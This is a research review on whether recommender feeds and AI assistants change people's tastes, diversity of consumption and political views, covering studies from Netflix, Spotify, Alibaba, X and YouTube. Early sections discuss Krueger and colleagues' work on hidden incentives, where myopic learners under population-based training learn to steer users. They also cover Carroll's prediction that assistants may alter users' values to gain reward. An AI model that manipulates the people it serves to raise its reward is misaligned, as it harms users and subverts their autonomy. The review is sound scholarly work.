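### Where clicks and predictability part company

When users can ignore what they see, a recommender can gain clicks by making them less predictable, as the previous section showed. For instance, raising a user's click rate from 5% to 50% increases the uncertainty about each click from 0.29 bits to 1 bit.

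A system rewarded for accurate predictions instead of clicks would gain by moving her the other way, from clicking 50% of the time to 5%. No fixed guess is right more than half the time for the 50% user, but always predicting "no click" would be right 95% of the time for the 5% user and every time for someone who never clicks.

The two goals coincide when the chance of a click is above 50%, since raising it from 50% to 95% increases clicks and brings the uncertainty back down to 0.29 bits. They also coincide when the user is certain to pick something and only the choice is uncertain, as in Carroll's simulation.

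The strong-left reader falls between these cases. The uncertainty about whether she will click on a left-wing article is 0.97 bits at her initial click rate of 40%, the same at 60%, and 0.81 bits at the ceiling of 75%. The recommender's strategy can therefore nearly double her click rate while making each click only slightly easier to predict. The recommender benefits from polarising her because she clicks more, and it would benefit just as much if her clicks became no more predictable. Ashton and Franklin nevertheless cite this simulation as having shown that a recommender can do its job better by making users more predictable.

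Carroll gives two more examples in his comment. Clickbait often maximises the chance of a click now but may make the user less predictable later. A system might also do best with a user whose tastes keep changing, as long as those tastes stay within a range where almost anything it recommends earns a high reward.

### Selection among myopic systems

Making a system myopic doesn't always remove the incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines recommenders trained to predict clicks accurately. Such a recommender could raise its score by learning what users click on or by steering them towards more predictable clicks. An incentive is "hidden", in the paper's terms, when it exists but the learning method doesn't act on it, and the paper examines what might reveal it.

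One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains the program half a point in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. A program that always defects therefore averages −½ a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A truly myopic program should still defect, because its objective covers only the current round. Simple myopic learners almost always defected.

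Then they added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners side by side, and at regular intervals replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes every learner's training settings. Each learner was still myopic, and the score was still the reward for a single round. But a learner that had been cooperating had a higher score because of its own earlier cooperation, so it was more likely to survive when the loop compared scores. Cooperation often took over in large populations, and did so more readily when the loop intervened frequently.

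One learner failed the test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning with a discount factor (γ) of 0 kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The program usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, where rewards are higher. It therefore attributed a benefit of its previous move to the current one. Setting γ to 0 is thus not quite enough to guarantee myopic behaviour.

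Krueger and colleagues also built a small news recommender. Placing an article at the top makes the type of reader who sees it more interested in its topic, and readers use the service more or less depending on how much the top article interests them. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. Typically, only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift in. Population-based training increased it only once accuracy was above 60%, and reduced it when the recommender was less accurate.

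A prediction score can also rise because the mix of readers changes. If the readers who are hardest to predict stop using the service, its average accuracy improves even though nobody has become more predictable.

Krueger and colleagues tried a countermeasure in which learners constantly swap environments, so that none benefits from the changes it has caused. It worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

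These experiments bear on Ammann's argument, in her reply to Carroll, that whether an influence is accidental or incentivised depends on where one draws the boundary around the optimiser. Her extreme case is an economy so thoroughly run by AI systems that the economy as a whole steers people, though no single system has that aim. A more ordinary case is a company that tests many versions of its feed and keeps the one with the most active users after six months. Each version may be myopic, but the company's choice reflects how those users changed over the six months.

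I would be careful not to take this analogy too far. Krueger and colleagues had 20 news recommenders compete and copied the winners every ten steps, whereas a company can run only a limited number of six-month experiments. In the simple tests, selection had less effect with fewer learners and longer intervals.

### What deployed feeds optimise

The published evidence on real feeds is mixed, and much of it is old. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that recommenders had traditionally been myopic, but that optimising for long-term engagement was a growing trend. They cited work on reinforcement learning, led by YouTube, Meta and others, which had significantly improved performance on real platforms. Kasirzadeh and Evans reported that Facebook had begun to build such systems into its platform. But Lankireddy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most recommendation methods, including most deep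 learning methods, still assume that users' tastes stay the same.

Even a feed that uses reinforcement learning may discount the future too heavily to reward changing a user's tastes. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a click 100 recommendations from now counts 37% as much as a click now, and a click 1,000 recommendations from now counts about 0.004% as much. Someone who scrolls past a few hundred items a day would reach that point within a week, so a change in taste that took months would hardly affect the objective. But if each step is a day or a whole visit instead of a single item, the same γ covers several months.

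To tell whether a particular feed has the incentive, outsiders would need to know its discount factor, what counts as a step, and which measurements the company uses to decide which version to keep. The 2022 reports don't settle this for the feeds of 2026, because companies can change any of these without users noticing.

Carroll's objection is less reassuring for AI assistants. In his comment, he predicts that developers will train most advanced systems on multi-step objectives, because a system that only imitates people can't be expected to outperform them. The user's values are then part of the environment that the system can change to earn more reward. He thinks this could happen even at a company with entirely good intentions, because nobody yet knows how to specify which changes to a person's values are legitimate.

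## Do recommendation feeds narrow what people watch, hear and buy?

A recommender can narrow what people choose even if it has no incentive to change their tastes. The most common method in online shops is collaborative filtering, which recommends things that similar customers have viewed or bought. It needs no information about the products themselves, but it can't recommend something that hardly anyone has bought yet.

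Popularity bias is the tendency of recommendation software to favour items that are already popular, whether or not they are better. Suppose 1,000 people have bought a camera. Two hundred of them also bought a best-selling memory card, and three bought a wrist strap that most of the others would have liked if they had known about it. The shop's software will recommend the card.

Retraining can then make the bias look like a preference. Suppose a shop sells two equally good novels, and by chance the first 100 buyers take 55 copies of one and 45 of the other. The software recommends the leader. If 20 of the next 100 buyers take the recommended book and the other 80 split evenly, the leader sells 60 copies and the other novel 40. These sales look like evidence that readers prefer the leader by three to two, although the recommendation produced the whole gap. If 80 of the 100 buyers followed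 the recommendation, the leader would sell 90 copies.

At Netflix, 80% of nearly 97 billion hours of viewing came from recommendations, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). This figure overstates how much recommendations change what people watch, because some of those viewers would have found the same programmes anyway.

Popularity bias need not narrow each person's choices. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar used a model and simulations to show that a recommender can introduce every customer to new products and still make the population's purchases less varied. This happens because the recommender often pushes different customers towards the same new products.

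### A simulation of retraining

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the effect of repeatedly retraining a recommender system. The 100 simulated users have fixed tastes, which recommendations cannot change. Ten new items appear in every round, and each user consumes one item that they have not consumed before. Users know almost exactly what each item is worth to them, but they favour items near the top of the list. The tenth item has to be worth 6.3 times as much to a user as the first for them to choose it instead.

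They compared six recommenders, including one that ranks items by popularity, one that orders them at random and an ideal one that uses each user's true tastes. In one version of the experiment, they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds. In the other, they trained each one after ten rounds and retrained it in each of the remaining 90.

Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users became by pairing users with similar estimated tastes and dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. Two users who have each consumed ten items, five of them in common, score 5/15, or one third. People with similar tastes should consume some of the same items, so the researchers subtracted the score the same pair would get with the ideal recommender.

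When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, but this extra similarity soon disappeared. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one produced extra similarity, which kept growing without making users better off. Randomly chosen pairs of users also became more alike, most of all under the popularity ranking. Users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour.

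These scores measure how much people differ from each other. Chaney and colleagues conclude that retraining leads users to consume a narrower range of items. But every simulated user consumes one new item per round whatever the recommender does, so the overlap scores can show narrowing only across the population. The simulation also compares recommendations with those of an ideal recommender that no company has, rather than with people choosing for themselves.

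The loop may be avoidable. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the training data to correct for the recommender's influence, which reduced the excess similarity and made users better off.

### An online shop with and without recommendations

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analyses a two-week test of recommendations that a large retailer ran on its Canadian website in August 2013. The data cover 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. Roughly a tenth of visitors saw a panel of products that people who viewed the same item had also viewed. Another tenth saw products that people had also bought, and the rest saw no recommendations.

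Aggregate diversity fell. Lee and Hosanagar measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally well and close to 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales. The coefficient was significantly higher in both groups that saw recommendations, especially the "also bought" group. In that group, the most popular of the retailer's detailed product categories made up 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% among visitors who saw no recommendations. The top five made up 14.5%, compared with 10%.

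Less popular products sold more with recommendations, but bestsellers gained more. If a bestseller goes from 100 sales to 120 and an obscure product goes from 10 to 11, the obscure product's share of their combined sales falls from 9.1% to 8.4%.

The effect on individual diversity is harder to judge. Only 16,774 visitors bought anything, and most bought a single item, so there is no variety in their purchases to measure. Average individual diversity was almost identical across the three groups. For films, however, individual diversity rose while aggregate diversity fell, as Fleder and Hosanagar's model allows. In the "also bought" group, more people bought across genres, but comedy had a much larger share of sales than any genre had among visitors who saw no recommendations.

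Lee and Hosanagar did not directly measure how much people differed from one another. But if a population's purchases become less varied while each person's stay as varied as before, people have probably become more alike. Purchases across the whole shop also suggest this, since customers explored more categories but similar customers explored the same ones.

Retraining would probably have a larger effect in a shop where everyone sees recommendations than it did in this experiment. The software relearned the links between products every three days, but 77% of the visitors in the experiment saw no recommendations, so most of the new data came from people the software hadn't influenced.

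### Personalised suggestions and popular ones

Streaming services often choose between personalised and popular suggestions for their home screens. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, analysed a two-week Spotify experiment from April and May 2019. It covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries, none of whom had ever streamed a podcast on the service.

All the users saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For 405,401 users, a neural network chose the ten podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The other 447,536 saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country.

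Personalisation increased the number of users who streamed a podcast by 36%. Among people who streamed at least one, the diversity of each person's listening across podcast categories, measured by entropy, was 11.5% lower on average. This comparison might have been misleading, because personalisation also attracted people who would not otherwise have streamed a podcast. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed one either way, and found almost the same drop, 11.3%.

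They also measured how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average mix for her group. By this measure, difference between people rose by 6%. (Holtz and colleagues call this aggregate diversity, a term that has a different meaning here.)

Personalisation therefore narrowed each person's listening and made listeners differ more from one another, as critics of filter bubbles would expect. The lower entropy also suggests that someone who knew a listener could more easily guess the category of her next podcast, although Holtz and colleagues did not test this.

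Both effects are modest, and part of them may come from how Holtz and colleagues counted streams. They counted each stream of a podcast with four category tags as a quarter of a stream in each category, so someone who plays only that podcast looks as varied as someone who splits her streams equally among four single-topic podcasts. Holtz and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop in diversity happened because the personalised podcasts had fewer tags. The newcomers may also have inflated the difference between people, since somebody who has played one episode looks like a specialist whatever her tastes.

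The popular list matters even more for interpreting the results, because it steers everyone of the same age, gender and country towards the same ten podcasts. Holtz and colleagues report how much listeners differed from one another separately for the home screen, where the shelf was, and for the rest of the app, where people searched or used their own libraries.

| Where the listening started | Users with popular suggestions | Users with personalised suggestions |
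|---|---|---|
| Home screen | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Elsewhere in the app | 0.769 | 0.772 |

On the home screen, listeners differed more from one another with personalised suggestions than with popular ones, but slightly less than they did elsewhere in the app, where they found podcasts for themselves. The comparison with the rest of the app was not experimental, and people who search for podcasts may differ from those who take suggestions. Still, the results suggest that the popular list made listeners more alike and that personalisation mostly undid this.

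### Switching personalisation off

In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Tianshu Sun and his co-authors tested the opposite change in an experiment on 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform. They stopped the home-page recommender from using personal data for a randomly chosen group, and its recommendations became significantly more concentrated on the same products.

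People also lost interest in the recommendations. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary from Sun's business school, reports that the click-through rate fell by 75% and the value of purchases by 81%. The losses were largest for small merchants and unusual products, while the change hardly affected large, well-known merchants.

The concentration result measures exposure, meaning what Alibaba showed people. The losses of small merchants suggest that purchases became more concentrated too, so aggregate diversity probably fell. Neither result shows whether each customer bought a narrower range of things. The losses may also have been large partly because the change was sudden. If a law permanently barred a company from using personal data, its engineers would have time to build a better recommender without it.

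Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. The effect on diversity will depend on what that version shows. If it shows a list of popular items, the results from Alibaba and Spotify suggest that users who choose it will all see much the same things. A feed of posts in date order from the accounts each user follows would still vary from person to person.

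Data on Europeans who turn profiling off would be less informative than the Alibaba experiment, because these users choose their feed, whereas Sun and his co-authors assigned customers at random. People who turn profiling off may already have had unusual tastes, or may use the platform less, so a difference between their viewing and everyone else's would not show the feed's effect.

### Why the results conflict

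*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model and Netflix data to estimate what viewers would have watched with different recommenders. It validates the model with an experiment that randomly varied the share of recommendations from different categories.

By these estimates, replacing Netflix's current system with random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and barely increase the overall diversity of viewing. Viewing would be much less diverse with either a popularity ranking or matrix factorisation. Matrix factorisation, which Netflix used about ten years earlier, infers users' tastes and titles' characteristics from a table of who watched what.

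The paper also separates two ways recommendations increase viewing. One is exposure, the effect of recommending a title to any user. The other is targeting, the additional effect of recommending it to the people whose viewing the recommendation changes most. Under the current system, targeting matters seven times as much as exposure, while under matrix factorisation the two matter about equally. This may help explain the difference in diversity, since a recommender that targets well depends less on showing everyone the same few titles.

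These estimates deserve more weight than the 2013 experiment when judging today's services, because they concern a much newer recommender. But they come from a model of viewers' choices, and none of the alternatives removes Netflix's recommendations entirely. The table lists them alongside the experiments.

| Service | Compared with | What was measured | Effect of the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
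| Canadian retailer, 2013 | No recommendations | Aggregate diversity | Lower |
| Canadian retailer, 2013 | No recommendations | Individual diversity | No clear change |
| Spotify podcasts, 2019 | Popular podcasts | Individual diversity | 11.5% lower |
| Spotify podcasts, 2019 | Popular podcasts | Difference between people | 6% higher |
| Alibaba | Recommendations without personal data | Variety of products recommended | Higher |
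| Netflix, 2025 estimates | Popularity ranking or matrix factorisation | Overall diversity of viewing | Much higher |
| Netflix, 2025 estimates | Random recommendations | Overall diversity of viewing | About the same |

Much of the disagreement about whole populations arises because studies compare recommendations with different alternatives. Personalised recommendations increase variety compared with recommending much the same things to everybody, but the retailer's software reduced variety compared with no recommendations. Both results can hold, because a shop could lose variety by introducing recommendations based on past sales and then recover some of it by personalising them better.

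Whether personalisation makes people more different from one another also seems to depend on what it is compared with. Spotify's listeners differed more with personalised recommendations than with a list of popular podcasts, but slightly less on the home screen than when they found podcasts for themselves. The retailer's customers seem to have become more alike than customers without recommendations. There is therefore some evidence that personalisation both narrows what each person chooses and makes people differ more, but the second effect may appear only in comparison with giving everyone the same recommendations.

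The comparison explains less of the disagreement about individual diversity. Holtz and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Claussen and colleagues (2019) also found that personalisation reduced individual diversity, even in parts of the website that weren't personalised. They suggest that their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's partly because they measured categories of content, whereas earlier work usually measured sales of individual products. This can't be the whole explanation because Lee and Hosanagar's main results also use categories, though their categories are much finer than Spotify's thirteen.

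The recommender's purpose may matter more. A shop can sell a memory card to someone who has just bought a camera, so recommendations based on purchases often lead customers from one category to another. A podcast recommender that starts from someone's existing tastes is more likely to suggest similar podcasts. This explanation would fit both results, though neither experiment tested it.

### Narrower choices and narrower tastes

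People may choose from a narrower range because they are shown less variety or because their tastes have narrowed. Lankireddy and colleagues describe a study of film recommendations by Nguyen and colleagues (2014), which found that the set of films recommended to users narrowed over time. This shows that users were exposed to a narrower range of films, but not that they would have turned down others.

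After the Spotify experiment ended, Holtz and colleagues followed users for about eleven weeks to see what they did without the recommender. The effects on the diversity of each person's listening and on the differences between people shrank quickly, and some disappeared. During the experiment, people in the personalised group had also listened to a slightly narrower range of podcasts (3.3% lower entropy) outside the home screen. This possible early sign of changed tastes also faded.

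The treatment was brief, however. Spotify removed the shelf as soon as a user had streamed or followed any podcast, and it varied how much it promoted podcasts in the following months. The follow-up is good evidence that a short nudge has no lasting effect on what people listen to, but, as Holtz and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show what years of personalised recommendations do. Lee and Hosanagar have no purchase data from after their two-week experiment, so they can't separate exposure from preference.

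A follow-up is harder to interpret if the recommender stays on. Suppose a video service promotes cookery to some of its users for a week, and they watch it because it is there. The service then retrains its recommender on what they watched, so it keeps showing them cookery. They will go on watching more cookery than other users, even if they like it no more than they used to.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a paper on one of China's largest short-video platforms, distinguishes this "policy updating" from persuasion and novelty. The distinction is especially important for short video because users watch at least the start of whatever the recommender picks. The platform's feed plays videos one after another and replays each one until the user scrolls on, whereas Amazon shoppers can easily ignore a recommendation.

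Longer records of behaviour exist, but they are observational. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They placed every song in a mathematical space where songs that often appear in the same playlists are close together, then measured how tightly each user's songs clustered. Unlike entropy, this measure gives a higher diversity score to a user who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant than to one who plays two Beatles songs.

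For the vast majority of users, songs from recommendations and other programmed sources were more similar to each other than songs they had chosen themselves. Users whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 had also moved away from programmed sources and towards their own playlists and collections.

These findings don't show that recommendations narrow people's tastes. As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for music when they want something different. The programmed sources also include charts and playlists made by human editors. The variety of a person's listening seems fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.72 between one month and the next and 0.56 between months a year apart.

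Streaming may also have widened people's listening overall. Anderson and colleagues cite research by Datta and colleagues, which found that using streaming services increased the amount and diversity of music people played. So a listener's recommended songs can be less varied than the songs she picks herself, even if her listening as a whole is more varied than it was before she subscribed.

A subscription service may have a commercial reason to avoid narrowing what its users listen to. Anderson and colleagues found that, among Spotify users who played similar amounts of music, those with varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year. Free users with varied listening were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. It isn't clear that variety causes people to stay, since devoted music lovers may both listen widely and keep their subscriptions. But if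 it does, a company that measures only the next few weeks of engagement could lose subscribers by giving them more of what they already like.

More varied suggestions don't necessarily drive people away in the short term. *WatchLens* (2026) reports a test with 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. Some viewers got a list of videos from the category they were already watching, and others got a mix of all five. Viewers with the mixed list returned to the main feed more often, but they left the platform at about the same rate as the others.

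Experiments that last a few weeks may miss the most important effect on taste. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes a mathematical model by Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto. In the model, people need some exposure to a style before they enjoy it, and they get bored after too much. One of Knight's simulated recommenders treats low engagement with an unfamiliar genre as evidence that the genre is bad. It eventually stops recommending anything new and repeats users' favourites until they are sick of them. A less accurate recommender gives users more enjoyment in the long run, because its mistakes introduce them to styles they come to like.

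Knight's model involved no human participants, and Dolan points out that a real test would take years. If Knight is right, taking the recommender away would reveal only part of its effect. A listener who had stopped playing jazz because her feed no longer offered it could go back to it. But someone who never heard enough hip-hop to start enjoying it would have no old habit to return to, so removing the recommender would not change what she listened to.

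## Do feeds push people towards extreme views that are easier to predict?

Russell says that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, which lets him blame feeds for political extremism as well as for narrower tastes. His argument is both that feeds make people more extreme and that extreme people's clicks are easier to predict. Either claim could be true without the other. A feed might turn mild conservatives into angry ones who read as widely as before. Lifelong activists might be very predictable but have formed their views long before they joined a social network.

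"Extreme" can also mean different things. Some researchers measure how far people's opinions on issues are from the middle. Others measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party, often with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone can loathe the other party and still want only a small change in the minimum wage.

### Experiments on feeds and political attitudes

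During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. They report that these users spent much less time on the platforms, saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and saw less uncivil content on Facebook. The change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. A companion experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, which changed how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources, also found no effect on polarisation. In a commentary on the election studies, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) says that they show the limits of changing feed algorithms to depolarise people.

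*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others. In 2023, X let people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The experiment randomly assigned active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed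 which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

A shift to the right makes a conservative more extreme but a liberal more moderate. The sample was too small to compare groups reliably, but Republicans and Independents seem to have moved right while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the algorithm widened the gap between Democrats and everyone else. The result may also be specific to X in 2023, when the algorithm gave conservative posts a larger share of the political content in both groups' feeds.

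In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) kept X's algorithm running but changed where hostile posts appeared. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 users installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of them made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved such posts down some users' feeds for a week and added more of them to others'. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

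The preprint of this study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that users who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, and users who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to at least three years of the long-term trend in the United States. But the 95% confidence intervals (0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79) almost reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny.

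This is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party. It doesn't show that X's ranking made anyone more hostile, because the control groups also had X's ranking.

It also doesn't show that hostility brings in more clicks, and a system would need that reward to learn to make people hostile. Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. But political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, so a feed that maximises engagement might show people more hostility by showing them more politics.

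For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,883 people to use a copy of YouTube's interface. In three of their four experiments, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. After each video, a balanced recommender offered two videos from each side of the issue, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

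Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, for instance, the share of liberal videos picked fell by 12 percentage points. But attitudes barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only clear effects, both from the same experiment, were rightward shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

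The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, in which a recommender leads people to more and more extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme throughout. The escalation had no detectable effect on their opinions. YouTube's own recommendations on these topics didn't escalate, and extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. But Liu and colleagues collected these recommendations without using anyone's viewing history, so a personalised feed might behave differently.

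| Experiment | Length | Change | Hostility to the other party | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Three months | Ranked feed to chronological | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| X, 2023 | Seven weeks | Chronological feed to ranked | No detectable effect | 0.12 standard deviations to the right |
| X, 2023 | Seven weeks | Ranked feed to chronological | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
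| X, 2024 | One week | Fewer hostile posts | 2.11 degrees warmer | – |
| X, 2024 | One week | More hostile posts | 2.48 degrees colder | – |
| Copy of YouTube, 2021–22 | 23 minutes on average | Slanted recommendations instead of balanced | No consistent effect | Largest clear effect 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 |

### What short experiments can miss

If a change of 2.11 degrees equals three years of the American trend, hostility has been growing by about 0.7 degrees a year. Even if feeds caused all of this growth, at a steady rate, they would make people only about 0.1 degrees colder in seven weeks and less than 0.2 degrees in three months. The margin of error in the re-ranking experiment was about 2 degrees, so an experiment of that size would almost certainly miss an effect this small. Feeds could therefore have a large effect over decades even if experiments lasting a few weeks detect none.

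Multiplying the short-term effects over longer periods would be equally wrong. If every week of extra hostile posts made people another 2.48 degrees colder, even the warmest would reach zero within a year. The effect must level off or fade, but Piccardi and colleagues ran their final survey the day after the experiment, so they can't say when. Party loyalty may also change more slowly than opinions about the news. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from Hodler's university, the University of St.Gallen, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows.

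Experiments on established users can also miss effects that have already happened. Gauthier and colleagues found that 11.7% of people who switched to X's algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so following these accounts would still affect what users saw if they switched back. The chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't.

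This may explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect on X, and perhaps why it had none on Facebook. It would also fit a 2018 experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. But X users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but these users may also have reacted differently for unmeasured reasons, such as a stronger wish to control what they see.

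An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If 1% of viewers in the YouTube experiments had moved halfway along the scale, the average would have moved by only 0.005. The smallest effects that the first three experiments could reliably detect were 0.02 to 0.04.

Finally, changing a few thousand people's feeds is different from changing everyone's. If angry posts stopped reaching anybody, politicians would have less reason to write them and journalists would have fewer to quote. Comparing treatment and control groups would miss this change in what people post and report, because it would affect both groups. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work, which treated the supply of videos as largely fixed even though video-makers respond to what a platform rewards.

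### Are extreme people easier to predict?

The feed experiments measured attitudes, feelings and engagement, but not how well anyone could predict a user's next click. They therefore provide no evidence on whether people with extreme views are easier to predict.

One reason to expect extreme views to be easier to predict comes from political science. In 1964 Philip Converse used the word "constraint" for how well we can predict a person's other opinions once we know one of them. He found much more constraint among candidates for Congress than among the general public. Strong partisans' opinions may also be easier to predict if they adopt their party's positions as a package.

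Suppose there are four issues, each with a left-wing and a right-wing side, and the public is evenly split on all of them. If people make up their minds on each issue separately, all 16 combinations of opinions are equally common. Knowing someone's view on one issue, such as abortion, doesn't help us predict their views on the other three, which leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. If everyone is instead left-wing on all four or right-wing on all four, we can predict the other three views with certainty from any one of them.

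Constraint is how consistently a person's opinions go together, which is different from how extreme those opinions are. A person can hold extreme opinions that don't usually go together, such as wanting to ban all abortions and nationalise every hospital. Someone who takes the mildest left-wing position on every issue is consistent without being extreme.

Constraint is also less useful to a feed than to a stranger. A feed that has recorded which articles the woman clicks on about abortion and about hospitals can predict her clicks on both topics, however unusual her combination of views. Constraint would help it mainly when a new issue came up. Even then, opinions don't determine clicks. A strong partisan may open an article from the other side to argue with it, and skip one from her own side because she already knows the arguments.

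A simulation by Ping Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2020), in *The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation*, comes closer to testing clicks. Its simulated users were based on nine political types that the Pew Research Center had identified in surveys. Some types have mixed views, such as the "devout and diverse", who lean conservative on abortion but liberal on race and health care. Each simulated user had fixed preferences across 14 topics and five political slants, and recommenders learned these from the user's reactions to real news articles. Users with more extreme preferences saw less varied articles and clicked on more of them.

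This is weak support for Russell's claim, since a higher click rate can make each click harder to predict. The result also seems to follow partly from how the simulation was set up. Because 92% of Pew's "solid liberals" think abortion should be legal in all or most cases, the simulation gives such users the most liberal position on abortion. It then uses the same 92% to set how strongly they prefer articles with that slant. Users from groups with high internal agreement are therefore both more "extreme" and more likely to click.

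The simulation does show that a recommender can serve people with mixed views poorly. A user who was conservative on most issues but liberal on health care got more conservative articles about health care than she wanted. Recommenders that compared the text of articles made this error because partisans use some of the same words on every topic. Those that compared users tended to treat a small group with mixed views as part of a larger group with more uniform views.

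Engineers can reduce this problem without changing anybody's views. In *Reducing Cross-Topic Political Homogenization in Content-Based News Recommendation*, Shivaram, Liu and colleagues (2022) designed models that give more weight to words specific to a topic and less to general partisan language. The models' recommendations were more accurate for simulated users with mixed views. These users were therefore hard to predict partly because of a weakness in the recommender, which learning could fix without steering them.

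A direct test would apply the same prediction method to real strong partisans and moderates, with equally detailed records of each. Neither the feed experiments nor these simulations did this. Even if the partisans were easier to predict, the reason might be their daily routines rather than their partisanship. To support Russell's claim, researchers would have to find that people became easier to predict after a feed made them more extreme.

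### Two camps instead of one

Suppose both claims are true, and feeds sort an evenly divided public into two camps, one left-wing on all four issues and the other right-wing on all four. The number of combinations of opinions falls from 16 to two, and the variety in the population falls from 4 bits to 1.

On average, people are no more alike than before. When they made up their minds on each issue separately, two people chosen at random agreed on an average of two of the four issues. With two equal camps, two people chosen at random agree on all four issues half the time and on none the other half, so the average is still two. A researcher who measured only average similarity would miss the change.

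A feed could make society more uniform by pushing everyone in the same direction. X's algorithm favoured conservative content for all users, including Democrats, but Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

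## Do AI assistants make people write and think alike?

A feed chooses among things other people have made, but an AI assistant produces the text itself. If millions of people ask the same few models for a slogan or the opening of a story, what they publish could become more alike even if nobody's tastes change.

### Why a model's answers cluster

A model trained to predict the next word gives common continuations a high probability. Suppose 60% of people complete the phrase "time is a" with "river", 30% with "thief" and 10% with "weaver". A model that has learned this perfectly gives each word a probability equal to its share.

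On its own, this wouldn't reduce the variety of metaphors in the population. If everyone used the model's first answer, rivers, thieves and weavers would appear as often as before. But a poet who had always called time a thief would now call it a river six times out of ten, like everybody else. In the entropy identity, population variety would stay the same while the difference between people would fall to zero.

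The software that picks words from these probabilities often makes the likely words even more likely. One setting, the temperature T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, but at 0.5 "river" goes from 60% to 78% and "weaver" from 10% to 2%. Another method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely words. With a top-p of 0.9, the software keeps adding words, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities total at least 90%, so it never writes "weaver".

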